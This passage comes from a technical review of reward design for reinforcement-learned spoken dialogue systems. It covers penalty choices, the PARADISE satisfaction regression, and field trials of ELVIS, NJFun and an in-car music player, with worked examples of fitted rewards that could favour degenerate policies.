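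The toy problems also encouraged this behaviour more than a real system would, because trying the values one by one is sensible with three values but not with a thousand. Bui and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of simplified models, since a policy that is good in the simplified model can be useless in the original task.

The travel system had one more penalty of this kind, −100 for greeting the caller after the first turn. In this model, the greeting worked as an open question. The simulated caller could reply with the departure city, the destination or both, whereas "Where are you leaving from?" asked only for the departure city. A system that had lost track of the call might therefore have gained by repeating the greeting. Since no call could score more than 10, the penalty amounts to a ban, and Williams and colleagues say that it expresses a design decision.

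Designers who wanted to ban an action often removed it, which is simpler than penalizing it. In his 2010 talk, Williams calls opening with a confirmation "just silly" and proposes a hand-written program that lists the acceptable actions at each point and lets the learning algorithm choose among them. Young and colleagues add that learning is faster when the algorithm has fewer absurd actions to try. Such rules can also guarantee that a system takes a password before it transfers money, which a penalty can only make likely. But Young and colleagues warn that a rule may accidentally exclude the best action. With a moderate penalty, a system can still guess the caller's station when the guess is good enough to be worth losing 3 points, whereas removing the action prevents even those guesses.

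### How sensitive were the policies?

Roy and colleagues describe their policy as extremely sensitive to the hand-set parameters, and say that what counts as optimal depends strongly on the reward design. They wanted the system to adjust its reward to users' actual satisfaction. Bui and colleagues found their policies "very sensitive to small changes in the reward model", especially to the relative sizes of the rewards, and had to experiment with the values. Both groups are reporting their experience, and neither paper shows a policy before and after such a change or reports how much worse the bad settings were.

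Small changes to the rewards can visibly change what the system does. When the travel system has heard nothing useful, six itineraries are equally likely, and selling one at random has an expected reward of −6.7. Giving up has a reward of −5, so the system gives up when the line is too noisy to understand. If the designer had set that penalty at −7, the system would sell the caller a random ticket. Similarly, a change of half a point decides whether the system opens the call with a strange, premature confirmation question.

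In both cases the two actions score almost the same, so a small change can swap them while barely affecting the average reward. Such a policy would look very sensitive to its reward in transcripts, but a designer who checks only average scores might not notice any change.

Some of the trouble may have come less from the reward than from the solver, the algorithm that computes the policy. Solving a POMDP exactly is impractical for all but tiny problems, so designers used approximate solvers, and two solvers could return different policies for the same reward. Bui and colleagues tried two, Perseus and ZMDP, on a virtual guide that gives directions in a concert hall. In one version, the Perseus policy scored 8.08, the ZMDP policy 6.84 and a hand-written policy 6.69. When they raised the recognition error rate to 0.6 in another version, the Perseus policy contained a state from which the dialogue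 never ended. A designer who saw only the endless dialogue might well have tried to fix it by raising the turn penalty.

Bui and colleagues found a useful surprise in some of their POMDP policies, which confirmed the same thing several times in a row. Their hand-written policies never did this, and improved a good deal when they copied the POMDP's strategies into them. However, they measured the improvement in simulation and with the same kind of reward, and a real caller might get tired of a third confirmation sooner than a simulated one.

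The reward also determines which hand-written design looks best. Williams and colleagues compared their POMDP with three hand-written designs. The one that confirmed every city came last at every error rate because its longer calls outweighed the gain in certainty. Confirming both cities takes at least two more turns, so under their reward it has to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. Under Flo's numbers, 1 point would be enough, and the design that confirmed every city might have come first. The POMDP beat all three designs, but it was the only one that an algorithm had fitted to the reward used to score them.

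### Varying the balance in six domains

Ultes and colleagues varied the weights systematically and published the results, which the earlier papers hadn't done. They wanted to find a good balance between success and dialogue length. They expected that too high a success reward would let the system take irritating actions, such as repeating itself, as long as it succeeded in the end. With too low a reward, it might offer unsuitable results before it had found out what the user wanted.

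The obvious method is to train a separate policy for each setting, which takes a lot of dialogues. They used multi-objective reinforcement learning instead, which keeps success and length as two separate rewards and combines them with weights:

reward = success weight × success reward + length weight × length penalty × turns

For each training dialogue, the program picked the weights at random. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from samples, estimated the value of each action from the belief state and the weights. Experience with one pair of weights therefore also informed its estimates for others. After 3,000 training dialogues, a single policy could act on any weights the researchers gave it. They tried nine settings, equivalent to success rewards between about 2 and 180 with a turn penalty of 1. Training nine separate policies as a check took 9,000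 dialogues.

The six domains were restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and in San Francisco, televisions, and laptops, all with simulated users and a simulated error rate of 15%. In every domain, the success rate rose with the success weight and then levelled off. Ultes and colleagues picked a weight by hand for each domain, near the start of the plateau but not right at its edge. They then trained ordinary policies on 4,000 dialogues, using either the usual success reward of 20 or the chosen weight.

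| Domain | Chosen success reward | Turns with 20 | Turns with chosen reward | Success rate with 20 | Success rate with chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Televisions | 30 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 75.7% | 80.5% |
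| Laptops | 47 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 44.6% | 54.6% |

(The paper's text gives the two San Francisco weights the other way round.) All the differences in success rate are statistically significant. On these figures, 20 was too low in five of the six domains. It was furthest off for laptops, where a user can specify 11 requirements, and closest for Cambridge restaurants, where a user can specify only three.

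The televisions row doesn't fit the explanation that the usual reward gave success too little weight. The policy trained with 30 succeeded more often and took no longer, so it was better by any reward that counts only success and turns, including the usual one. The same is true for hotels in San Francisco. For laptops, the policy trained with 47 took 1.2 more turns, but with 20 for success and −1 per turn it still scores 2.2, while the policy trained on that reward scores 1.4.

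Scoring the other domains this way gives the same result. In all six, the policy trained with the larger success reward does at least as well on the usual reward, though the two policies are practically level in San Francisco restaurants. For Cambridge restaurants, the larger reward was the usual 20, and the policy trained with it beats the other even when success is scored as 14.

If the algorithm had found the best policy for a success reward of 20, no other policy could have scored higher on that reward. So after 4,000 dialogues, the baseline policies were still some way from the best possible for their own reward. On a simulated laptop task with the same error rate, Casanueva and colleagues' hand-written policy succeeded in 89.6% of dialogues, which suggests how large the gap was. The larger success reward seems to have helped mainly by making learning easier, probably because when most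 dialogues fail, an occasional success stands out more against the turn penalties if it's worth 47 rather than 20.

That makes the results a less useful guide to what a success is worth. With a better algorithm or more training, the advantage of 47 over 20 might shrink or disappear, while the policy would become more willing to keep a caller on the line for a small chance of success. The experiment couldn't have detected the irritation that Ultes and colleagues worried about, because it used simulated users and measured only success and the number of turns.

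The method's one clear failure was for Cambridge restaurants, where the multi-objective policy made a low success weight look safe, but policies trained separately as a check showed that it wasn't. Ultes and colleagues attribute the error to the way their Gaussian process related one set of weights to another, and say that a minimum success weight would have caught it. They also wanted to choose the balance between success and dialogue length automatically. In this study people still chose it, but they used curves of success rates and dialogue lengths, which are easier to judge than a pair of numbers such as 20 and −1.

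## How does PARADISE turn satisfaction ratings into reward weights?

PARADISE takes the weights from callers' satisfaction ratings, whereas Ultes and colleagues, twenty years later, chose each success reward by looking at curves. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) developed PARADISE at AT&T to settle comparisons that earlier evaluations had left open. Their example was Danieli and Gerbino's study of two Italian train-timetable systems. Agent A confirmed explicitly, with questions such as "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?", while Agent B confirmed implicitly in its next question. Agent A completed more tasks and used fewer utterances to repair misunderstandings, but its calls were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether these advantages mattered more than the longer calls.

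A designer choosing between 20 and 47 points for success has to decide how much success matters relative to the caller's effort. The success rate doesn't measure effort, and minimising effort alone would favour a system that hangs up. Satisfaction ratings reflect both, but they require a survey after every call and don't show what pleased or annoyed the caller. Walker and colleagues treated satisfaction as the goal and used statistics to estimate how much success and effort each contribute to it. With those weights, designers can score a call without surveying the caller. A year later, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998) proposed using that score as the reward for a system that learns.

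### Measuring success

PARADISE begins with a table of the information that the system and the caller must exchange. For a simplified timetable task, the table lists the departure city, the arrival city, the time of day (morning or evening) and the train's departure time. Each caller gets a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, so the experimenters know the right values in advance. Because the table contains no questions or confirmations, experimenters can use it to compare systems that conduct the call in different ways.

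A raw percentage of correct values would flatter systems with easy tasks, since anyone guessing between morning and evening is right half the time. Walker and colleagues therefore used kappa, a statistic that researchers already applied to agreement between human annotators:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the scenario at the end of the call, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. To estimate P(E), the experimenters square the share of scenarios in which each value is correct and add up the squares.

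In the paper's invented data for 100 calls, Agent A gets the time of day right in 85. Half the scenarios require morning and half evening, so P(E) is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. Agent A gets the departure city right in only 78 calls, but with four cities to choose from, P(E) is 0.265 and κ is again 0.70. Pooled over all four entries, κ is 0.777 for Agent A and 0.555 for Agent B. Pooling raises κ somewhat, because P(E) is then calculated as if a guesser might answer "Milano" when the question is about the time of day. For a single call, κ is 1 if all four values are right, 0.46 if two are, and 0.19 if one is.

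Unlike the usual 20-point bonus, kappa gives credit for partial success. But it scores a wrong value the same as a missing one, whereas Levin and colleagues' date system penalised the two separately. Walker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 1998 and added that kappa gives no extra credit for finding the caller an express instead of a local train.

### From ratings to weights

The costs can be anything the designer wants to minimize, such as utterances, seconds, or requests for help. Agent A's sample call takes 23 utterances, ten of which repair the confusion between Torino and Trento. Agent B's call takes ten utterances, one of which is a repair: "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening." This utterance counts as half a repair because it also supplies the time of day.

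PARADISE measures satisfaction with a questionnaire. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues (1997) asked callers nine questions after each call to ELVIS, a system that read email over the telephone. The questions included whether it was easy to find the message they wanted, whether ELVIS understood them, and whether they would use it regularly. Most answers became a number from 1 to 5, and the sum was the caller's satisfaction score.

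The measures are on different scales, so the next step is to normalise them. The analyst subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. Calls in the worked example average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a call of 23 utterances becomes (23 − 38.6) / 18.9, or −0.83. With N standing for this normalisation, the performance function is

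performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the costs. Linear regression then finds the weights α and wᵢ that bring the predictions closest to the callers' actual ratings, in the sense of making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

Walker and colleagues demonstrate this on 16 invented calls, eight for each agent, with ratings from 1 to 6. These averages summarise them:

| Calls | Number | Rating | Utterances | Repair utterances |
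|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, all values right | 6 | 2.3 | 43.5 | 26 |
| Agent A, some values wrong | 2 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 30 |
| Agent B, all values right | 4 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| Agent B, some values wrong | 4 | 1.5 | 42.3 | 19 |

(In this data, unlike in Danieli and Gerbino's study, Agent A needs more repairs than Agent B.) A first regression on κ, utterances and repairs finds that utterances add nothing significant. A second one without them gives

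performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

This explains 92% of the variance in the ratings, so the squared errors of the predictions add up to 8% of what they would be if every prediction were the average rating. Agent A's average performance is −0.44 and Agent B's is 0.44, so Agent B performs better even though it gets more values wrong. With only 16 calls, however, the difference is not quite statistically significant.

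In the original units, each repair utterance lowers the predicted rating by 0.12 points, and raising κ from 0 to 1 increases it by 2.1. A fully successful call therefore raises the rating by about as much as 18 repair utterances lower it. Designers need this kind of ratio, and it is close to the usual 20 to 1, although the usual ratio penalizes turns instead of repairs.

Without normalisation, the weights depend on the units of each measure. They would be 2.1 for κ and 0.12 for repairs, which makes success seem far more important, but if κ ran from 0 to 100, its weight would drop to 0.021 without any change in the callers' opinions. The normalised weights compare typical differences in each measure. One standard deviation more repairs lowers predicted satisfaction about twice as much as one standard deviation less κ.

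The drawback is that a normalised weight also depends on how much its measure happened to vary. If nearly every call in an experiment succeeds, differences in success can't account for much of the difference in ratings, so it gets a small weight however much callers care about success. Anyone using the function as a reward must also keep the averages and standard deviations from the original calls, because normalising each new policy's calls by their own averages would give every policy an average performance of zero.

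Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) point out in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* that the ratings need normalising too. Earlier papers hadn't mentioned this, but the worked example gives weights of 0.40 and 0.78 only if the ratings are normalised. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also advise converting predictions back to the original scale, because the error is then smaller relative to the rating. This is mostly because normalised ratings are often close to zero, and dividing an error by a number near zero gives a large result. The ranking of the calls is the same on both scales.

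Walker and colleagues also applied the weights to parts of a call. For the exchanges that repair a misheard departure city, they calculated a performance of −0.28 for Agent A's method and 0.45 for Agent B's, and concluded that a system able to use either should use Agent B's. A learning system could use such scores to reward individual decisions instead of whole calls. This assumes that weights fitted to whole calls also hold for parts of calls, which Walker and colleagues say needs testing.

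### What a fitted weight means

The regression describes how ratings varied with success and repairs across 16 calls, under the two policies that Agents A and B followed. It can be used to predict the rating of another call to the same systems, but a learning algorithm needs an estimate of how ratings would change if the system behaved differently.

Of the three measures, the number of utterances correlates most strongly with the ratings, at −0.91. The regression dropped it because it also correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs, so it adds little information once the repairs are known. Dropping it barely affects the predictions. But a reward based on the regression doesn't penalize length, so the system can ask any number of unnecessary questions as long as none of them counts as a repair.

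An analyst could just as well have kept utterances and dropped repairs. The normalised weights would then be 0.23 for κ and −0.81 for utterances, and the function would still explain 87% of the variance. The two functions predict these ratings almost equally well, but the second gives success little more than half the weight and penalises utterances instead of repairs. The data give little reason to prefer either function as a reward.

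Suppose a learning algorithm tries to maximise the paper's own function and evaluates hanging up at once. No values would be right, so κ would be about −0.09, and there would be no repairs, which gives a predicted rating of 3.1. The average rating was 2.75 for all 16 calls and 2 for Agent A's calls, so by this measure Agent A could improve by hanging up on everyone. The real ratings don't support this. All six calls with a wrong value had at least 18 repair utterances, and none was rated above 2. Because no call failed quickly, there were no data on quick failures, and the prediction for them only extends the regression's straight line.

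In the date example, hanging up was the best policy when the designer set the penalty for an empty form too low. Here nobody chose the weights by hand, and they fit the ratings very well, but the result is similar. A policy optimised on a fitted function tends to leave the range of the data, because the algorithm searches for calls that score better than any in the data, and those are often of a kind nobody has rated.

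Correlated measures can also give a weight the wrong sign. Suppose that six callers gave these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Call | Turns | Repairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 6 | 1 |

A regression on the unnormalised numbers subtracts 0.07 points for each turn and 0.5 for each repair, which seems reasonable. But if the fourth caller had been in a better mood and given a 4, the regression would add 0.39 points for each turn and subtract 1.25 for each repair. The new function would reward the system for longer calls, yet it would still explain 94% of the variance. Turns and repairs rise almost together, so the regression can separate their effects only where they don't. The clearest case is calls 3 and 4, which have the same number of repairs but differ by two turns, so changing one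 caller's rating can reverse the sign of the weight on turns.

The second function predicts a rating of 10.5 for a 20-turn call without repairs, on a scale that ends at 5. None of the six callers had a long call without repairs, so the data contain no counterexample to this prediction. A learning algorithm would quickly exploit it by filling calls with confirmations or any other turns that don't cause trouble.

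Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend removing one of any two measures whose correlation is stronger than 0.7, and warn that such pairs aren't always obvious. In their data, the number of help messages had a correlation of 0.7 with the difference between the numbers of system and caller turns. They also say that no normalised weight can be larger than 1, but this is guaranteed only for uncorrelated measures. With the fourth caller's rating changed to 4, the normalised weight on repairs is −1.9, which is a useful warning that the measures are correlated.

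If the analyst removes turns from this dataset, the weight on repairs settles at −0.62 and the function still explains 91% of the variance. This solves the statistical problem, but the reward no longer depends on dialogue length. The designer of a learning system would then have to add a turn penalty by guesswork, the guesswork that PARADISE was supposed to avoid.

A system may also be able to improve a measure without making callers more satisfied. In the combined data from ELVIS and TOOT, a train-timetable system, the strongest predictor of satisfaction was the recognition score, which measures how accurately the recogniser captured the task-related information in each utterance, averaged over the call. A system can raise that score by asking only yes/no questions, whether or not callers like them. For TOOT, the number of caller interruptions was also a significant predictor. If the reward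 penalises interruptions, a system could increase its reward by preventing callers from interrupting.

Walker and colleagues proposed testing whether the weight on recognition reflects a real effect by installing a better recogniser, repeating the study with new callers, and checking whether satisfaction rose by the predicted amount. They had no better recogniser at the time. The closest they came to this test was an earlier email study comparing two versions of ELVIS. The version that led callers through narrow questions had a recognition score of 0.90, against 0.72 for the version that let them take the initiative, but total satisfaction didn't differ significantly. However, only 12 people took part, and the version with better recognition also needed more turns from them (21.9 against 15.3), which may have offset some of the benefit.

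### How well does it predict?

Engelbrecht and Möller (2007) report in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* that PARADISE functions usually explain less than 60% of the variance in the ratings they were fitted to. Predicting new ratings is harder. Engelbrecht and Möller fitted functions to 84 dialogues with a smart-home system and 197 with a restaurant guide, then predicted each user's ratings with functions fitted only to the other users' data.

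Forbes-Riley and Litman (2006), in *Modelling User Satisfaction and Student Learning in a Spoken Dialogue Tutoring System*, tested whether a function would transfer between two versions of a physics tutor, one with a recorded human voice and the other with a synthetic one. They also split each group of students in half and tried to predict one half's ratings from the other's.

| Test | Variance explained in the fitted ratings | Variance explained in new ratings |
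|---|---|---|
| Smart home, new users | 58% | 20% |
| Restaurant guide, new users | 47% | 24% |
| Tutor, recorded voice to synthetic | 27% | 0.1% |
| Tutor, synthetic voice to recorded | 7% | 2% |
| Tutor, best result between halves of a group | 69% | 23% |

PARADISE is hard to apply to the tutor. Each student filled in one questionnaire after five dialogues, so the ratings couldn't be used to tell a good dialogue from a bad one. The two groups also had only 28 and 29 students, and the program selected its predictors from 25 candidates. With that many candidates, some will fit a small group by chance, and the six functions had almost no predictors in common.

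Engelbrecht and Möller reply that there is no need to predict individual ratings. Some people rate the same experience more generously than others, so experimenters average their ratings. Engelbrecht and Möller found that the predictions matched average ratings much better than individual ones. In the smart-home study, they had corrupted users' words to imitate four levels of recognition accuracy. Both the real and the predicted ratings fell quickly once accuracy dropped below 73%. In the restaurant study, the predictions reflected users' strong dislike of a synthetic voice, but not the difference between their ratings of two human voices.

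This answer works well for evaluating a system and partly for training one, since a learning algorithm also averages over many calls. But the test held out only users, not versions of the system, so each prediction used other people's ratings of the same versions, and no such ratings exist for a newly learned policy.

The restaurant study also compared explicit with implicit confirmation, a choice that a policy has to make. Users rated the two almost identically (p = 0.89, where a value below 0.05 counts as significant). The predicted ratings for new users differed more (p = 0.08). Engelbrecht and Möller count this as agreement because neither difference is significant. But a learning algorithm would act on the predicted difference without testing its significance. It might accept longer calls or more failures to get the kind of confirmation with the higher predicted rating, although users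 were indifferent.

Findings conflict on whether a function fitted to one system can predict satisfaction with another. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, fitted functions to part of the data from three systems, tested them on the rest, and concluded that they "generalize well". Forbes-Riley and Litman cite work by Walker and colleagues from that year as an example of a function having low accuracy when applied to a different system. Möller (2005), in *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems*, found that changing the user group or the system configuration significantly affected the predictions.

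Hajdinjak and Mihelič provide the clearest case of weights changing with the policy. They ran two experiments with a telephone weather service in which a person secretly interpreted what callers said. In the first, with 76 callers, that person also chose the system's replies. In the second, with 68, a newly written dialogue manager chose them. The two resulting satisfaction functions had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, satisfaction depended mainly on how often the system replied that it had no data (a normalised weight of −0.69). In the second, that count made no significant difference, and satisfaction depended on how much of the system's talk went into checking earlier information, how long the tasks took, and κ.

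Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the lack of data stopped bothering callers because the new dialogue manager steered them towards information that was available. If they are right, the first function was out of date as soon as the policy improved. An algorithm trained on it would have kept avoiding a problem that was already solved, and would not have been penalised for the excessive checking that callers now disliked. The designer would have to survey callers again after each substantial change of policy, even though one of PARADISE's main attractions was that the surveys could stop.

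Their functions explained 44% of the variance in the first experiment and 18% in the second. After they discarded about 10% of the data as outliers, the figures rose to 58% and 26%. Removing outliers is common in regression, but a reward function must also handle unusual calls, because a partly trained policy will produce many of them.

Engelbrecht, Kühnel and Möller (2008), in *Weighting the Coefficients in PARADISE Models to Increase Their Generalizability*, found that the weights depend on a system's main problems, particularly how often it misunderstands its users. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it subtracts the same amount for each turn regardless of how the rest of the call is going. Walker and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 1997 and suggested adding terms for combinations of measures if the data required them.

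Another remedy is to fit several models and use those that agree on a given dialogue. Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller (2010) tried this in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, using two kinds of probabilistic classifier instead of regression on ratings of transport, restaurant and smart-home systems. The predictions of one classifier trained only on the transport calls had a correlation of −0.24 with the actual ratings. Combining models raised the correlation to 0.47 at best, which Engelbrecht and colleagues still considered too low for practical use.

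### Is satisfaction the right target?

Kate Hone and Robert Graham objected in 2000 that the PARADISE questionnaire rested on neither theory nor sound empirical work. They argued that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The email study suggests that they don't. Callers who had to take the initiative found ELVIS slower, harder to understand, and worse at understanding them, yet their total scores didn't differ significantly from those of the other callers. Some questions also concern things a dialogue manager can't change, such as the quality of the synthetic voice.

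Hajdinjak and Mihelič added up only the four answers that they thought reflected the dialogue manager's performance. In their second experiment, this raised the variance explained from 26% to 46%. But they had chosen those four partly because a regression could predict them well, so we should expect some improvement. Forbes-Riley and Litman report similar results whether they used the sum, the average or a single answer. The sum and the average of the same answers always give the same fit, so only the results for single answers are relevant to the objection. Even those are weak evidence, because every version explained so little of the variance.

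Satisfaction can also differ from task success. For both ELVIS and TOOT, Walker and colleagues found that κ did not significantly predict satisfaction once the regression included the caller's own belief that the task was complete, which sometimes disagreed with κ. A caller who writes down the wrong departure time but hangs up happy counts as satisfied, and a reward fitted to such ratings gives the system no incentive to correct the mistake. Efficiency also mattered less than researchers often assumed, and in TOOT no efficiency measure was significant. Walker and colleagues suspected that people judge elapsed time poorly and notice confusion and requests to repeat themselves much more.

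A tutor's purpose is to teach, and Forbes-Riley and Litman cite earlier studies in which features of tutoring associated with more learning were either unrelated to students' satisfaction or associated with lower satisfaction. When they used the same method to predict students' test scores after the lessons, it transferred far better. A function fitted to the students who heard the recorded voice explained 56% of the variance in their scores and 64% of the variance in the scores of students who heard the synthetic voice. Part of this success must come from the students' pretest scores, which all these functions included and which no tutor can change.

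## What happened when learned policies met real callers?

Designers have to let people use a newly learned policy to find out whether they like it. Walker's *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011; first published in 2000) tested ELVIS, the telephone email system, with a reward fitted by PARADISE. Singh and colleagues tested NJFun with a reward for task completion alone. Rieser and Lemon's *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011) tested an in-car music player whose reward came from a small study in which people secretly played the part of the system.

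| | ELVIS | NJFun | Music player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | fitted to satisfaction | +1 for exact completion, −1 otherwise | fitted to ratings of how easy the task was |
| Training | 219 calls, 73 people | 311 calls, 54 people | about 20,000 simulated dialogues |
| Test | 18 calls, 6 people | 124 calls, 21 people | 204 typed dialogues, 17 people |
| Compared with | random choices | random choices | imitation of human operators |
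| Task completion | 85% to 94%, as callers saw it | 52% to 64% | nearly all, with both policies |
| Ratings | 27.5 to 31.7 (scale 8 to 40) | no significant change | ease 4.8 to 5.5 (scale to 7) |

### ELVIS

ELVIS had to learn how to make three choices. It could lead the caller through narrow questions or say "I've got your mail" and wait for a request. It could summarise a folder by both sender and subject, by whichever was more informative, or by whichever the caller chose when asked. When several messages matched a request, it could start reading the first one, only list them, or list them and tell the caller what to say next.

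In training, ELVIS made each choice at random and then kept it for the rest of the call to avoid confusing callers. Each caller made three calls with two tasks in each, such as finding out when and where a meeting would take place. The learning state had 18 values, which allowed 1,062,882 policies in theory. But because choices stayed fixed within a call, callers encountered only 18 combinations of the three choices. Walker concedes that a conventional experiment could perhaps have compared them all.

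The fitted reward, with N standing for normalisation as before, was

performance = 0.27 N(completion) + 0.54 N(recognition) − 0.09 N(interruptions) + 0.15 N(rejections)

Completion is whether the caller believed the task was done. Interruptions and rejections are measured as shares of the utterances in the call. The function explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and 38% in calls left out of the fitting. That is much better than the 20% to 24% Engelbrecht and Möller found for new users. But Walker held out calls at random, so the fitting data usually included other calls by the same people.

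Surprisingly, the weight on rejections is positive. A rejection is a message such as "I didn't understand you", so the function, read literally, gives ELVIS credit for telling callers that it has not understood them. The credit isn't negligible, since with 85% of training calls completed, a rise of five standard deviations in rejections would make up for a failed task.

Fromer (1998), in *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System*, found a positive weight on rejections in earlier ELVIS data and called it "nonintuitive". Fromer suggested that it may reflect trade-offs with other measures, or that rejections work like help messages. The second explanation is plausible because ELVIS often repeated the options in full after a rejection. A rejection may also be better than acting on a wrong guess, the usual alternative when recognition fails. Among calls with equally poor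 recognition, those with more rejections may contain fewer wrong guesses.

Any of these would explain the ratings, but none would make the weight safe to optimise. If Walker had let ELVIS set the confidence threshold for accepting an answer, it might have learned to reject answers that it had heard correctly. Walker had fixed both the threshold and the messages, so the policy could affect rejections only indirectly, through its other choices. In training, ELVIS rejected 8% of utterances when callers had the initiative and 4% when the system did, so the term slightly favoured the version that callers liked less. The difference in recognition score (0.72 against 0.88) easily outweighed it.

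The learned policy led callers through narrow questions and immediately started reading the first matching message. Its summaries gave both sender and subject at the start of a call, then switched to the shorter kind after the first task. No training call can have contained that switch, because ELVIS used the same kind of summary throughout each one. The estimates for summaries had also not settled.

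Walker didn't test this summary policy. Outside an experiment, ELVIS would have no way to track how many of the caller's tasks were done, so the tested version used the shorter summary throughout. The shorter summary had the higher value on average and only a slightly lower one at the start of the call. Walker acknowledges that the tested policy may not have been optimal.

| Measure | All training calls | Training calls with system initiative | Test calls |
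|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 27.5 | 28.9 | 31.7 |
| Caller believed task complete | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions per call | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Rejections | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 312 | 339 | 369 |

Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Using system initiative could have achieved a third of this rise without a learning algorithm, since the training calls that used it already averaged 28.9.

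Most of the improvement in satisfaction came from something the reward didn't measure. Recognition has the heaviest weight in the reward and is the main reason the algorithm preferred narrow questions, yet the test calls scored no better on it than the average training call, and clearly worse than the training calls with the same kind of initiative. Interruptions, which the reward penalises, went up. Only completion improved, and the fitted function predicts that this would raise satisfaction by about 0.07 standard deviations. The actual rise was at least 0.26, because scores between 8 and 40 can't have a standard deviation above 16.

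The difference may have come from the callers. With only six callers, one or two generous raters could produce much of it, and nobody called the old version at the same time for comparison. The way ELVIS read and summarised messages may also have pleased people without affecting any of the four measures, but Fromer's averages for three combinations of reading and summary strategies differ by only about 1.5 points of satisfaction.

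The calls also became almost a minute longer. The reward had no term for length, so training didn't discourage longer calls, and the extra time evidently didn't hurt the ratings. Walker's callers were all new to ELVIS and had only a few messages in each folder. Someone who checks a full inbox every morning might feel differently about a 26-turn call, and Walker expects preferences to change as people gain experience.

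The choice of reading strategy has a similar limit. Walker points out that reading the first message does little harm because callers can interrupt. The policy therefore relies on interruptions, which the reward penalizes, but the penalty made little difference because its weight was only 0.09.

### NJFun

NJFun's reward depended only on whether all three slots matched the caller's instructions. The system could choose whether to confirm each value and how open to make its questions about the activity and the place, but it always asked for the time with a narrow question.

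The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and became more directive if it had to ask again. For the activity, the second question allowed only an activity as an answer. For the location, the policy usually asked for the town but also accepted a time. It mostly confirmed values when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the confidence level at which it stopped confirming differed between slots and depended on how the call had gone. Singh and colleagues say they would not have predicted such a complex pattern.

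Some of the complexity may be due to chance. The algorithm picks whichever of two actions has the higher estimated value, however small the difference, and eight states near the end of the dialogue occurred fewer than ten times in training. Because there was no turn penalty, an unnecessary confirmation lowered the score only if it led to a mistake, so the data often provided little evidence about whether to confirm.

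With 21 new callers, completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Singh and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit when the system leaves a slot open but gets nothing wrong. That score rose significantly, from 1.72 to 2.18 out of 3 (p = 0.029), although the algorithm hadn't optimised it.

The baseline was again a system that chose at random among sensible options. To compare the learned policy with hand-written designs, Singh and colleagues looked for training calls in which the random choices happened to match each design. Of the 12 calls that matched the learned policy, 10 succeeded. The best conventional design, which always used open questions and always confirmed, succeeded in 7 of 11 matching calls, and the other four designs succeeded in fewer than half of theirs.

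This makes the learned policy look better than it was, because the algorithm chose it based on those same training calls. With new callers, it succeeded in 64% of calls, the same rate as the conventional design's 7 out of 11. Eleven calls are too few to show that the conventional design would have done equally well, but the trial also doesn't show that the learned policy was better.

Callers' opinions barely moved. After each call they said whether it had been good, so-so or bad, and rated four statements from 1 to 5:

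| Measure | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Callers may still care about success. If completing the task added a whole point to a caller's rating, twelve more completed tasks in every hundred calls would raise the average by only 0.12, which a trial with 21 people would probably miss. The ratings do rule out a large improvement in how people experienced the system.

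Singh and colleagues also report a "move to the middle" that averages don't show. On all five measures, fewer callers gave very good or very bad ratings than in training. They have no firm explanation. A system acting at random may produce some unusually smooth calls and some unusually awkward ones, while a fixed policy treats callers more evenly. Or the policy may have prevented some disasters with questions that made good calls more tedious. The reward can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it gives the same 1 point to a pleasant success and an irritating one.

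The policy did not help everyone equally. Singh and colleagues divided the calls into each person's first two tasks, which they labelled "novice", and the remaining four, which they labelled "expert":

| Calls | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two tasks | 66% | 55% | below 0.3 |
| Last four tasks | 46% | 69% | below 0.001 |

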